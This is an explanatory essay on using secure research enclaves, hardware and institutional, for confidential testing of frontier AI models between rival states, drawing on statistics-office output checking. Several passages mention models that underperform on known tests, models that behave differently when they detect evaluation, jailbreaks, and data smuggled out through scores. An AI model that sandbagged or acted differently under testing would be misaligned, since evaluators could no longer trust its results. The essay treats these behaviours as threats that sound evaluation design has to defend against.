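# Secure research enclaves as a model for testing frontier AI across borders

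## What an enclave is and what a cross-border model test needs

A secure research enclave is a controlled environment where outsiders can work on confidential material but take away only approved results. Statistics offices run enclaves so that economists can analyse tax or census records without removing them. Health services run them for patient data, usually calling them safe havens or trusted research environments. In the last few years, AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits have begun to try a similar arrangement for testing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Those trials took place between organisations on good terms. Such testing is harder to arrange between states that distrust each other.

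Suppose an institute in state B wants to put 2,000 secret biology questions to an unreleased model owned by a company in state A, a rival state. The institute hopes to learn how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and wants to take home a score, perhaps broken down by topic. A structured test like this is called an evaluation. The company is the developer, and the institute is the evaluator.

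The company has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them and can run them has the model. The institute has to protect its test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that had read them could train its model to underperform on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only on those. Questions can also end up in training data without bad faith. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. A list of 2,000 questions about pathogens would also reveal to state A something about what state B's experts know and fear.

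The usual ways of running the test therefore fail. If the institute sends its questions through the company's normal online interface, the company receives them in plain text. If the company sends its weights to the institute, it has given the model away, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. They propose a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions.

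A test between states needs more than secrecy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), who had the United States and China in mind, also require that the evaluator test the right model and that the test measure what it is supposed to measure. The company in state A could load a weaker version of its model, and an institute that saw only answers might never notice. Nor can an enclave establish whether 2,000 questions capture the danger. Scher and Thiergart regard securing an evaluation as mostly a narrow engineering problem and making it effective as a long scientific one.

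### How far into the model the evaluator sees

How much the company exposes depends on the kind of test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopted three terms from software testing, and later writers on AI evaluation have mostly kept them.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough for the institute's test if the institute only wants the share of correct answers. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If the model picks the wrong option on a multiple-choice question, a black-box tester records a failure, while a tester who can read the probabilities may find that the right option came a close second and that a little more training could change the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models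 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of by repeated sampling, but may also let them work out details of the model's size and architecture.

White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the activations (the internal values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the ability to alter the model. One test that needs it looks for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and respond differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its own model, Mythos Preview. Detectors reading the model's activations found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo is an evaluator arguing for more access, so it has a stake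 in the conclusion, but the figures come from Anthropic. They matter to the institute because a good score on 2,000 questions offers little reassurance if the model behaves well only when tested.

Researchers draw the boundaries between the levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as white-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. An agreement between states would therefore have to list the permitted operations, because a promise of "grey-box access" alone would invite disputes. It would also have to specify how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

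Casper and colleagues describe another category, "de facto white-box" access, which is close to a specification for an enclave. The evaluator may run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, from interpretability work to fine-tuning.

### Two things called an enclave

The word has two main meanings, and the protections they offer point in different directions.

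In official statistics, an enclave is an institution. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes how it works. Researchers apply with a named project, and the statistics office vets both the researchers and the project, then decides which records they may see and where. They analyse detailed records either in a supervised safe room, such as a US Federal Statistical Research Data Center, or on a secure remote server, such as the DataLab of the Australian Bureau of Statistics. To take results out, they apply again, and staff examine what they want to remove. This step is called output checking, and the checkpoint is often called an airlock. These controls protect the office's records from visiting researchers, but the office could access any secret a researcher brought in. The institute in state B is a visitor with a secret of its own.

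In computing, an enclave is a piece of hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a lockbox. A program and data go in, a result comes out, and nobody outside, including the machine's owner, should be able to watch or alter what happens in between. To prevent this, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

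Attestation lets outsiders check what software is running in the enclave. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of that software. The signing key derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates authenticating the corresponding public key. Both the company and the institute can therefore check, before sending anything, that a genuine chip is running the program they agreed on.

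A hardware enclave thus protects whoever puts data in from whoever runs the machine. Protecting two users from each other takes an additional step, which Trask and colleagues explain with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, announces which is larger and deletes everything, and each checks the attestation before either enters a balance. The test that the institute wants works the same way, with weights and questions as the inputs and a score as the output.

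The enclave still requires some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. Knodel and colleagues extend this requirement to everyone who handles the hardware from factory to installation, and add that the chip's design must be free of flaws. The chip also cannot determine whether a result should be released. If both sides approve a program that releases too much, the enclave will still release the results. Somebody has to read the program and decide whether to approve it, which is institutional work like that of output checkers.

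Deeper tests create a greater need for an institution. An agreed program works well for a fixed list of questions, but white-box work is exploratory, and the other side must approve new code for each new experiment. Scher and Thiergart suggest that for such tests it may be better to send inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would in effect be a safe room for AI models, which again raises the problem of finding a host.

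"Enclave" has another use in AI security, where *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls the isolated networks that hold a developer's most sensitive models "weight enclaves". These protect the developer's weights from theft but do not by themselves help an outside evaluator.

### The Five Safes, restated for a model test

Statistics offices commonly think through access decisions using the Five Safes, a framework that began in 2003 at the UK's Office for National Statistics. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, attaches a question to each of the framework's five dimensions. Each question has a counterpart in the case of states A and B.

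| Dimension | For a statistics office | For the test between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Do both governments accept the purpose of the test, and what state B may do with the score? |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | What could either side's staff do if they were working for an intelligence service? |
| Safe data | Could the records themselves identify someone? | What would a copy of the weights, or of the questions, be worth to the other side? |
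| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Does the room or chip prevent copying by the visitor and by the host? |
| Safe outputs | Do the results give anyone away? | Could the score, or anything released with it, reveal weights, questions or dangerous biology? |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. Desai and colleagues liken the dimensions to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, and an office can loosen one if it tightens others. Bailie and Gong judge that an office running a physical enclave has high control over people, projects and outputs and very high control over settings, so it can let researchers see detailed data. A model test would need to rely on settings and outputs in the same way, because little can be done to make its data less sensitive. An office can remove the names from a file, but removing parts of a model would leave the institute with a different model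 from the one it came to test.

The "safe people" question is difficult to apply between rival states. Desai and colleagues find that most problems with academic users are mistakes, that researchers who ignore inconvenient rules come next, and that hostile use is a serious concern only for data on the open internet. They therefore recommend training that brings researchers to share the data owner's goals. Training will not do that for the staff of a rival state. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) points out that a malicious user can describe a safe project and then put the data to another use, and that banning the user afterwards does not undo the harm. Such users are unusual for a statistics office, but states A and B should plan for them, so the restated "safe people" question concerns what people could do, whatever they intend.

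### The parties and the question

The test involves six parties: the developer, the evaluator, the host who owns or runs the building and machines, the chip maker and the two governments. Much depends on which of them are independent of each other. If the company in state A is also the host, the institute's questions sit on its rival's machines. If the host is in state B, the company's model is exposed instead. A host in a third country would need the trust of both sides. The chip maker's home state may also be able to give it orders. The assumption that the host and chip maker will not collude is fairly safe for two companies under one legal system, but much less safe for the institute if both firms answer to state A.

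The governments also complicate the evaluator's role, because in the case of A and B the evaluator may answer to the same government as the group feared to be planning to steal the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of giving evaluators access to models and lists state-sponsored groups among the main threats for model theft. The study, which Google supported, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators.

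Evidence can therefore show whether an enclave would work only if we specify which tests it would be used for, between which parties, and what they would still have to take on trust. In a 2024 trial, the UK's AI Safety Institute put biology questions to a model supplied by Anthropic inside a hardware enclave, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The setup closely resembled the case of states A and B, but Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the model was GPT-2 and that both it and the questions were already public. The trial is therefore evidence only for black-box testing between friendly parties who have nothing to lose if their trust is misplaced.

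Other kinds of evidence fill different gaps. Design analysis can identify where a secret might leak, but not how often it will. The operating records of statistics offices and safe havens cover years of real use by people who mostly intended to follow the rules. Audits and breach investigations show how controls that looked sound on paper failed in practice. The only evidence of how real adversaries behave comes from inspections of one state's technology by another, and those inspections did not involve AI models. Trials with AI models can show that the system runs. Laboratory attacks on hardware enclaves test whether it can withstand someone trying to break it, though a failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Incidents in which a tested model acted on its surroundings concern a danger that census data does not pose. The record of which governments get to test, including any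 talks between the United States and China, shows what states and companies have been willing to allow, which may be much less than the technology permits.

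## Design analysis: what must be kept secret and where it can leak

The company in state A and the institute in state B each need something the other would rather hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with sets. Let $P$ be what a party wants to keep private and $R$ what it requires from the other side, with $M$ for the model's owner and $E$ for the evaluator. If $P_M$ and $R_E$ overlap, the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. If $P_E$ and $R_M$ also overlap, the problem is mutual.

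Besides the model's weights, the company may want to hide its architecture, its training data and methods, the way it samples answers and the details of its safeguards. In their 2026 proposal for double-blind tests, Trask and colleagues add the inference code, the program that runs the weights to produce answers, because it can contain trade secrets of its own. Evaluators have a use for most of these. To find out how much the model could help someone build a weapon, for instance, the institute would want a version without safeguards, which is the version the company has most reason to protect.

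The second overlap is less obvious, since the company does not need to read the questions. It needs assurance that the institute is keeping to the agreed test and protecting whatever it learns. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the institute at work, which exposes the questions. This conflict comes from how the company checks, so it would shrink if something other than the company's own staff could do it.

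The institute also has reason to hide its methods. Bucknall and colleagues note that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from cues such as speed and steering wheel position, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need to detect the test. Developers can promise not to keep records of an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator may be unable to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

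One objection to this much secrecy is that it limits how much the developer can help the evaluator. After the evaluator now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer can tell the evaluator more about the model instead, although the evaluator may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. They are more sympathetic to the objection that outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators. States A and B would have to agree on an accreditor, which is about as hard as agreeing on a host.

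### Five properties of a controlled flow

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general way to examine such arrangements. It defines structured transparency as a flow of information that follows rules fixed in advance about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about the contents. The paper divides the task into five properties and illustrates each with the example of a mailed letter.

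Input privacy means that a machine can process the weights and the questions without anyone seeing them, just as the postal service carries a sealed letter without reading it. This is the main property that a hardware enclave provides.

Output privacy concerns what the recipient can infer from a result about the inputs that produced it. The institute should not be able to infer the model's weights from the result, and the company should not be able to infer the test questions. Encryption does not prevent this, because the recipient is supposed to read the result.

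Input verification corresponds to the signature. The institute needs proof that it tested the right model. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and code during the test, and inspectors compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Any change to the model breaks the match, and developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart therefore also suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

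Output verification assures the institute that the agreed program produced the score and that nobody has tampered with it. Attestation provides this assurance if both sides know what the program does.

Flow governance covers who may change the rules. The 2020 paper compares it to shipping the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open. In the double-blind proposal, code runs only after both sides approve it, and whoever launches the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch it off. This protects both sides, but it also lets either block a test whose result it fears. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's early deployments let the model's owner refuse any question, and propose legislation to compel cooperation. A law in state A would not reassure state B much, so the obligation would have to come from an agreement between them.

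Privacy and verification are in tension. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the five properties to AI, notes that input and output privacy alone can leave recipients unable to tell whether the information they receive is accurate.

Trask and colleagues also describe three problems with older arrangements in the 2020 paper. Anyone who receives a copy of a secret can do what they like with it (the copy problem). It is often hard to prove one fact without revealing others, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman an address as well as an age (the bundling problem). A trusted third party brought in to help could also misuse all the information it sees (the recursive oversight problem). Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary with full sight of the evaluation, which would be better placed to spy than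 anyone else in either country. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptographic tools can do a great deal to address the bundling and oversight problems, but concede that nothing will fully solve the copy problem.

The company also wants to keep its inference code secret from the institute, but attestation is useful because both sides can read the program before they trust it. The double-blind proposal addresses this by breaking the code into elementary operations. The company may redact parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts call only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out. The institute may hide parts of its scoring code on the same terms. This method is demanding, and in the 2026 pilot the evaluator agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody had checked in this way.

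Even a complete list would not rule out leaks, because hidden code still shapes the result that leaves the enclave. If the company receives the answers, its inference code could hide fragments of the questions in them. The parties can prevent this by sending the result only to the institute, but the institute's hidden scoring code could then encode extra information about the model in the score. How much either side could smuggle out depends on how much the enclave releases.

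### Which kinds of access create which risks

Hurel and colleagues looked at leaks from the developer's side in their May 2026 study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on 39 experts and three online workshops, whose participants included staff of frontier AI companies. The study divides the risks of outside testing into seven categories:

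- model theft, whether by taking the weights or by imitating the model
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the company built the model to build a similar one
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden flaw
- jailbreaks, which get the model to ignore its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, in which an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login
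- access persistence, in which access outlasts permission.

The study then uses a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. Selected ratings follow, with a dash where the study gives none.

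| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Altering the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
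| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that altering a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall and that no type is free of risk. They rate even a black-box tester as having a medium chance of contributing to theft. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative, and some of the threats they are based on remain hypothetical.

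The matrix has two larger gaps for states A and B. First, the Google-supported study leaves out government regulators, so it does not consider a visitor who answers to a rival government. Second, its categories cover harm to the developer and misuse of its model, but not the developer learning the evaluator's questions, which is half of the mutual privacy problem. Some of the safeguards it recommends would increase that risk. It proposes logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to guard against theft, and having the developer review the pattern of their queries to guard against capability reconstruction. If the company did either in the ordinary way, it would see the institute's test.

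### How much a size limit protects

One common safeguard limits how much data may leave, whatever the data contains. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting the bandwidth of remote tests to make large thefts difficult to carry out and easier to notice. UK Biobank, a British health research database, has limited file sizes.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows what such a limit can do. Suppose that the weights take up one trillion bytes and that the enclave lets out at most 10 megabytes, or 10 million bytes, a day. A thief who used the whole allowance every day would need

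1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100,000 days,

or about 274 years. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, at some cost in quality, the job would still take 68 years. The limit has to apply to everyone together, however. A hundred accounts with 10 megabytes each could take the full set in 1,000 days.

The institute's 2,000 questions, at 500 bytes each, total 1 megabyte, so they could all leak on the first day using only a tenth of the allowance. For the full set to take a year to leak, the enclave would have to release no more than about 2,700 bytes a day, which is still five questions.

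A size limit therefore protects weights very well but does almost nothing to protect small secrets. The company has small secrets as well as the institute. A description of the model's architecture, or of a training trick that saved the company months of work, might fit on a page. Secrets can also leave in a visitor's memory, which no checkpoint can search. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

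The sum also covers only what passes through the checkpoint. Someone with physical access to the machines might bypass the checkpoint, and Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia does not design its chips' protections to withstand advanced physical attacks.

### Scores or transcripts

Because small secrets can fit within any practical size limit, the parties also have to decide what kind of result may leave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that would reveal only the final result of an evaluation to the other side, but that result could be anything from one word to several thousand pages. The table below extends the example, assuming ten topics of 200 questions each and answers of 2,000 bytes each. The second column gives the most information each kind of result could carry, even if someone rigged the program.

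| What leaves | Most it can carry | What the institute gains | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model crosses an agreed line | Very little from a single run |
| One score out of 2,000 | 11 bits | A comparison with other models | Very little from a single run |
| Ten topic scores | 77 bits | Where the danger is concentrated | What state B chose to test, if the company sees them |
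| A mark for every question | 250 bytes | A way to spot faulty questions | A detailed profile of the model's abilities |
| Full transcripts | 4 megabytes | The reasons for success or failure | Training material, hazardous advice and the questions themselves |

A score can take 2,001 values, from 0 to 2,000, so it carries about 11 bits. The questions contain 8 million bits, so a rigged program could hide only a tiny fraction of them in one score. Repeated runs weaken this protection. If the institute runs the test twice and leaves out one question the second time, the difference between the scores shows how the model did on that question. An agreement would need to limit the number of runs as well as the form of the result.

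A bare score is safe largely because it reveals so little. If the model gets 600 questions right, the institute cannot tell whether the model failed the other 1,400 because it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. Charnock and colleagues say that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help distinguish these cases. State B would care a great deal whether the model lacked the knowledge to culture a pathogen or merely declined to explain how.

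A demonstration by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined shows that a summary can hide how inaccurate a search was. An outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents of non-public training data for mentions of three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI, which held the data, inspected them and released only a summary. For one of the agents, a common respiratory virus, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. The partners could calculate these error rates because they knew in advance which documents were relevant. In a real test the evaluator would not know this, and could receive a summary based mostly on irrelevant documents without being able to tell. EleutherAI suggested that a developer might release a small sample of documents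 so that the evaluator could check the results.

Transcripts remove much of this uncertainty, but they can help a rival copy the model through distillation, which means collecting one model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Distillation doesn't require the original weights, so the 274 years it would take to export them offer no protection. A limit of 10 megabytes a day would still allow 5,000 answers of 2,000 bytes each to leave daily, or about 1.8 million a year. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. The alleged abuse was of OpenAI's ordinary interface and involved no break-in.

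More detailed answers make copying easier. Researchers have used next-word probabilities to recover part of a commercial model, including the width of its internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could manage this risk, which is plausible for companies that can sue each other but less so for A and B. They also describe a hypothetical program that recognises the systematic querying that extraction requires. If it ran inside the enclave, it could warn the company without showing it the questions, as a review by staff would. A simpler protection is to limit the number of answers. Two thousand answers on biology are a modest training set, and the company could refuse to let the institute submit new questions every day.

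The model's answers may also need to be kept secret, because if it gives useful help with biological weapons, the transcripts contain that help. The more alarming the result, the less willing state A should be to let the evidence cross the border. RUSI's list of safeguards includes rules for how evaluators store and transport transcripts, and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. That duty makes sense between partners, but the institute could hardly describe what it had found without revealing something about what it had asked.

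The parties could keep the transcripts inside the enclave and release only the scores. That works for multiple-choice questions, which a short program can grade. Free-form answers need a judge, a person or another AI model, and people still seem to want to read them. The 2026 double-blind proposal describes sending aggregate figures to the evaluator, but in its pilot the evaluator's staff decrypted and assessed the answers. If an independent checker reads the transcripts before release, that person sees the questions and the hazardous answers together, which brings back the recursive oversight problem.

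### White-box work without handing over the weights

So far the institute has only asked questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) regards this black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but credits it with testing the whole system as it would behave in practice, without requiring the auditor to understand the model's design. A finite number of questions can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only try many conversations, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal values represent the user's politics at all. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander.

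Casper and colleagues argue that developers can allow such work while the weights stay on their own servers. Evaluators could develop their analyses on a mock version of the model and then send them through a specially built interface, or they could work in a secure room at the company. But withholding the weights does not by itself keep them secret. They warn that a tester who receives the products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the weights. For example, if the activation is 2 and the product is 0.6, the weight must be 0.3.

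The model's size helps the company protect its weights. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. A tester who can see only the layer's inputs and outputs needs 10,000 independent examples to solve for the weights, and the outputs alone then contain as many numbers as there are weights. In general, nobody can recover weights exactly from less information than the weights contain. A strict limit on everything that leaves the enclave therefore protects the weights whatever the tester does inside, and the institute can receive a few summary numbers from each experiment without coming close to a copy.

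The same is not true of the company's smaller secrets, because an evaluator who explores the internals for a week will learn about the architecture without downloading anything. Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. Between A and B, that adjudicator would be another party who could see both sides' secrets.

Some white-box tests also alter the model, which the RUSI matrix rates as the most dangerous kind of access. Much of that danger can be avoided if the institute works on a separate copy that the enclave deletes afterwards, because the institute then cannot plant a flaw in the version the company releases. The institute could still learn how to remove the safeguards, and state B could use that knowledge on any other copy it obtained.

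The arrangement protects the institute's secrets less well than the developer's. Bucknall and colleagues object that Casper and colleagues' proposals all leave the model on the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to watch the test. Under the mock-version scheme, the developer also reads and approves the evaluator's code, which may be the institute's most valuable secret in white-box work. A developer that knew which internal signal the institute reads as a sign of deception could try to train the model not to produce it.

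Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for deep tests but considered it unfeasible across borders in 2025, because states may see foreign inspectors as spies and no global authority exists to send neutral ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest replacing the inspectors with an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both states build together, which would experiment freely on the model and report only a conclusion. They estimated that AI systems able to do this confidential work were one to four years away, and cautioned that they would have to become much harder to manipulate. States A and B would also have to agree on which AI model to build the bot from, and each would need to be sure the other had not tampered with it.

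## The operating record of statistics offices

For more than two decades, statistics offices have let outsiders analyse microdata, the individual records of people, households and firms behind published statistics. National offices led the way by opening safe rooms in the early 2000s, according to *Building human networks to drive forward innovations in international data access* (Wiltshire, Lichtwardt and Bishop, 2024). In July 2026 ONS, the UK's Office for National Statistics, counted 868 current projects in its Secure Research Service. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reported more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time. Few users of such services are likely to be spies, but the services have had to develop ways to check results daily, and some have extended access to other countries.

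### Three ways to use records without taking them away

With on-site access, the researcher travels to a safe room and works on a computer that the office controls. Staff can check who comes in and watch what they do. The main drawbacks are the cost of travel and the short length of most visits.

With a remote desktop, the records and software stay on the office's server, and the researcher sees only an image of the screen. The office can disable copying and printing and cut the connection at any time, but it cannot stop someone at the other end from photographing the screen. An office that worries about this can require researchers to connect from a supervised safe room, which may be in another country.

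In remote execution, the researcher sends a program, and the office runs it on the data and returns only the results. This is the safest arrangement for the data's owner but the most awkward for the researcher, who has to write programs for records they have never seen.

The Luxembourg Income Study, which marked its 40th anniversary in 2024, has used remote execution across borders for many years. Countries supply it with records on household income and wealth, subject to their own privacy restrictions. Users register for a year at a time and submit programs through a web page. LIS, the data centre that runs the study, says the system usually returns results within a couple of minutes.

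That speed is possible because software does most of the checking. It examines each program before running it and each result afterwards. Very long results and commands that could print individual records trigger an alert, and staff then review the job by hand. For debugging, LIS offers small artificial files that users can download, with a warning not to draw conclusions from them. Casper and colleagues propose that evaluators develop their analyses on a mock model, which would serve the same purpose.

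Remote execution would suit much of the institute's white-box work, because the institute could run experiments on the weights without seeing them. But the countries in the Luxembourg study gave copies of their records to a host abroad, and users let that host read their programs. The company would be reluctant to hand over its weights on those terms, and the institute's programs would reveal its questions to the host. Checking programs against a list of suspicious commands can catch an attempt to print a record, but a patient user can sometimes work out a record from ordinary averages.

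### What output checkers look for

The simplest rule requires each figure to be based on a minimum number of records. If a village has one dentist, the average income of its dentists is that dentist's income. *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, gives five as an example minimum. *Output checking* (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026) describes a new tool at Statistics Netherlands that flags numbers below 10.

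Dominance rules cover figures that include enough records but depend mostly on one of them. Suppose six companies have total sales of 100 million, with 90 million from the largest and 6 million from the second largest. The second largest can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest sold at most 94 million, which is within 5% of the truth. A dominance rule would block the total. Many services leave this rule out, which *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) attributes to data providers who are not concerned about dominance. In a model test, the problem would arise if one long task carried most of the marks for a topic, because the topic score would then reveal how the model did on that task.

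Differencing means subtracting one safe figure from another to obtain an unsafe one. Suppose the ten people in an office earn 40,000 on average, and another table shows that the nine without the director earn 30,000 on average. The director's salary is then

10 × 40,000 − 9 × 30,000 = 400,000 − 270,000 = 130,000.

Both averages pass a minimum of five, and a checker who saw only one of them would have no reason to stop it.

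If an enclave releases the total scores from two runs of a test that differ by one question, subtracting one total from the other reveals the model's mark on that question. With enough overlapping sets of questions, someone could reconstruct the mark for every question from the totals alone.

The two tables in the salary example could come from researchers working separately. Chien (2024), in *ABS DataLab output checking tools*, warns that results from different projects at the Australian Bureau of Statistics can each meet its strict rules and still create a risk of differencing. Checking for this by hand soon becomes impractical. If 868 projects each published one table from the same data, a checker would have to compare 868 × 867 ÷ 2 = 376,278 pairs.

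Automation has not fully solved this problem. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes a British tool, ACRO, which at the time did not check for differencing across tables, partly because it assesses each result as the researcher produces it. The Australian office has tested software that alters figures slightly but consistently, so that subtraction no longer gives an exact answer. States A and B could alter test scores in the same way, though this would make the scores somewhat less precise. They would also have far fewer results to compare than a statistics office, so they could keep a complete list and check each new score against it.

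Offices differ in how strictly they apply their rules. Most UK services let a researcher ask for an exception if a result is important and reveals nothing about anyone. The *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), from SACRO, a British project to automate part of the checking, reports that such requests arrive most weeks or every few weeks. This discretion would cause trouble between A and B, because the side that lost an argument over an exception would suspect the checker's motives. Rigid rules would not fully solve the problem, because services with supposedly fixed rules all end up allowing informal exceptions, according to Green and colleagues. An agreement between the two states would therefore need a procedure for exceptions from the start.

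### The assumption of good faith

Output checkers mostly look for accidental disclosures. Green and colleagues advise services to assume that researchers are not falsifying results to extract data, are not hiding information in their files and are telling the truth when they ask for exceptions. They say there is good evidence for all three. States A and B have to plan for hostile users, so they could not safely make any of these assumptions.

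A checker looking for small counts would miss data hidden in a table's extra decimal places. Suppose a program releases a table of 100 averages, each with six more decimal places than anyone needs. Six digits can take a million values, which is about 20 bits of information, so the table could hide about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is half the length of one of the institute's 500-byte questions. Rounding every figure would remove the hidden space, but a checker would insist on rounding only if they were considering deliberate smuggling.

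According to the SACRO statement, outputs present the lowest risk to confidentiality among the Five Safes. That ranking depends on the other controls, especially the vetting of researchers. If one side cannot vet the other's staff, output checking has to stop deliberate theft as well as mistakes.

Some results are hard to check even when everyone is honest. Researchers increasingly want to take out machine learning models trained on confidential records, and these models can contain details of individual people. Green and colleagues say that specialists can recognise definitely safe and definitely unsafe models, but that most fall in between. White-box testers face the same problem when they train small detectors on a model's internal values. The institute might want to take such a detector out, and neither side could easily tell how much the detector revealed about the company's model.

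### Errors, delays and costs

Statistics offices have published little about how often their checkers make mistakes. Green and colleagues found little evidence or agreement about what a service should measure, and suggested counting the outputs that one checker misses and another catches. The SACRO statement called on services to monitor the error rates of both people and software. Chien says only that manual checking at the Australian office is not free from human error. Bär and colleagues report that the risk of errors at Statistics Netherlands had increased because staff were checking more datasets, and more complex ones, largely by hand and with limited capacity.

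The usual safeguard is to have two people check each result. Green and colleagues recommend that the second person check only the results the first has passed, which saves work but may make the second checker overconfident. This safeguard has no published success rate either, so nobody can say how many disclosive results get past both checkers.

The same gap makes trials of automated checking hard to interpret. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that a Scottish health data service ran the SACRO software on results from past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The case study gives no figures, and matching a human is reassuring only if the human is accurate.

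The SACRO statement says that checking one result should take minutes, but that some facilities need ten days to clear requests because they receive so many. ONS's *Service updates* asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days. In 2011, *Task 3. Output checking*, by ESSNet on Statistical Disclosure Control, a European network of statistics offices, already warned that wider use of secure facilities made the checking burden heavier. Demand has kept growing since. Sessions on the Australian system rose 55% in a year, from 15,520 in 2020–21 to 24,037 in 2021–22.

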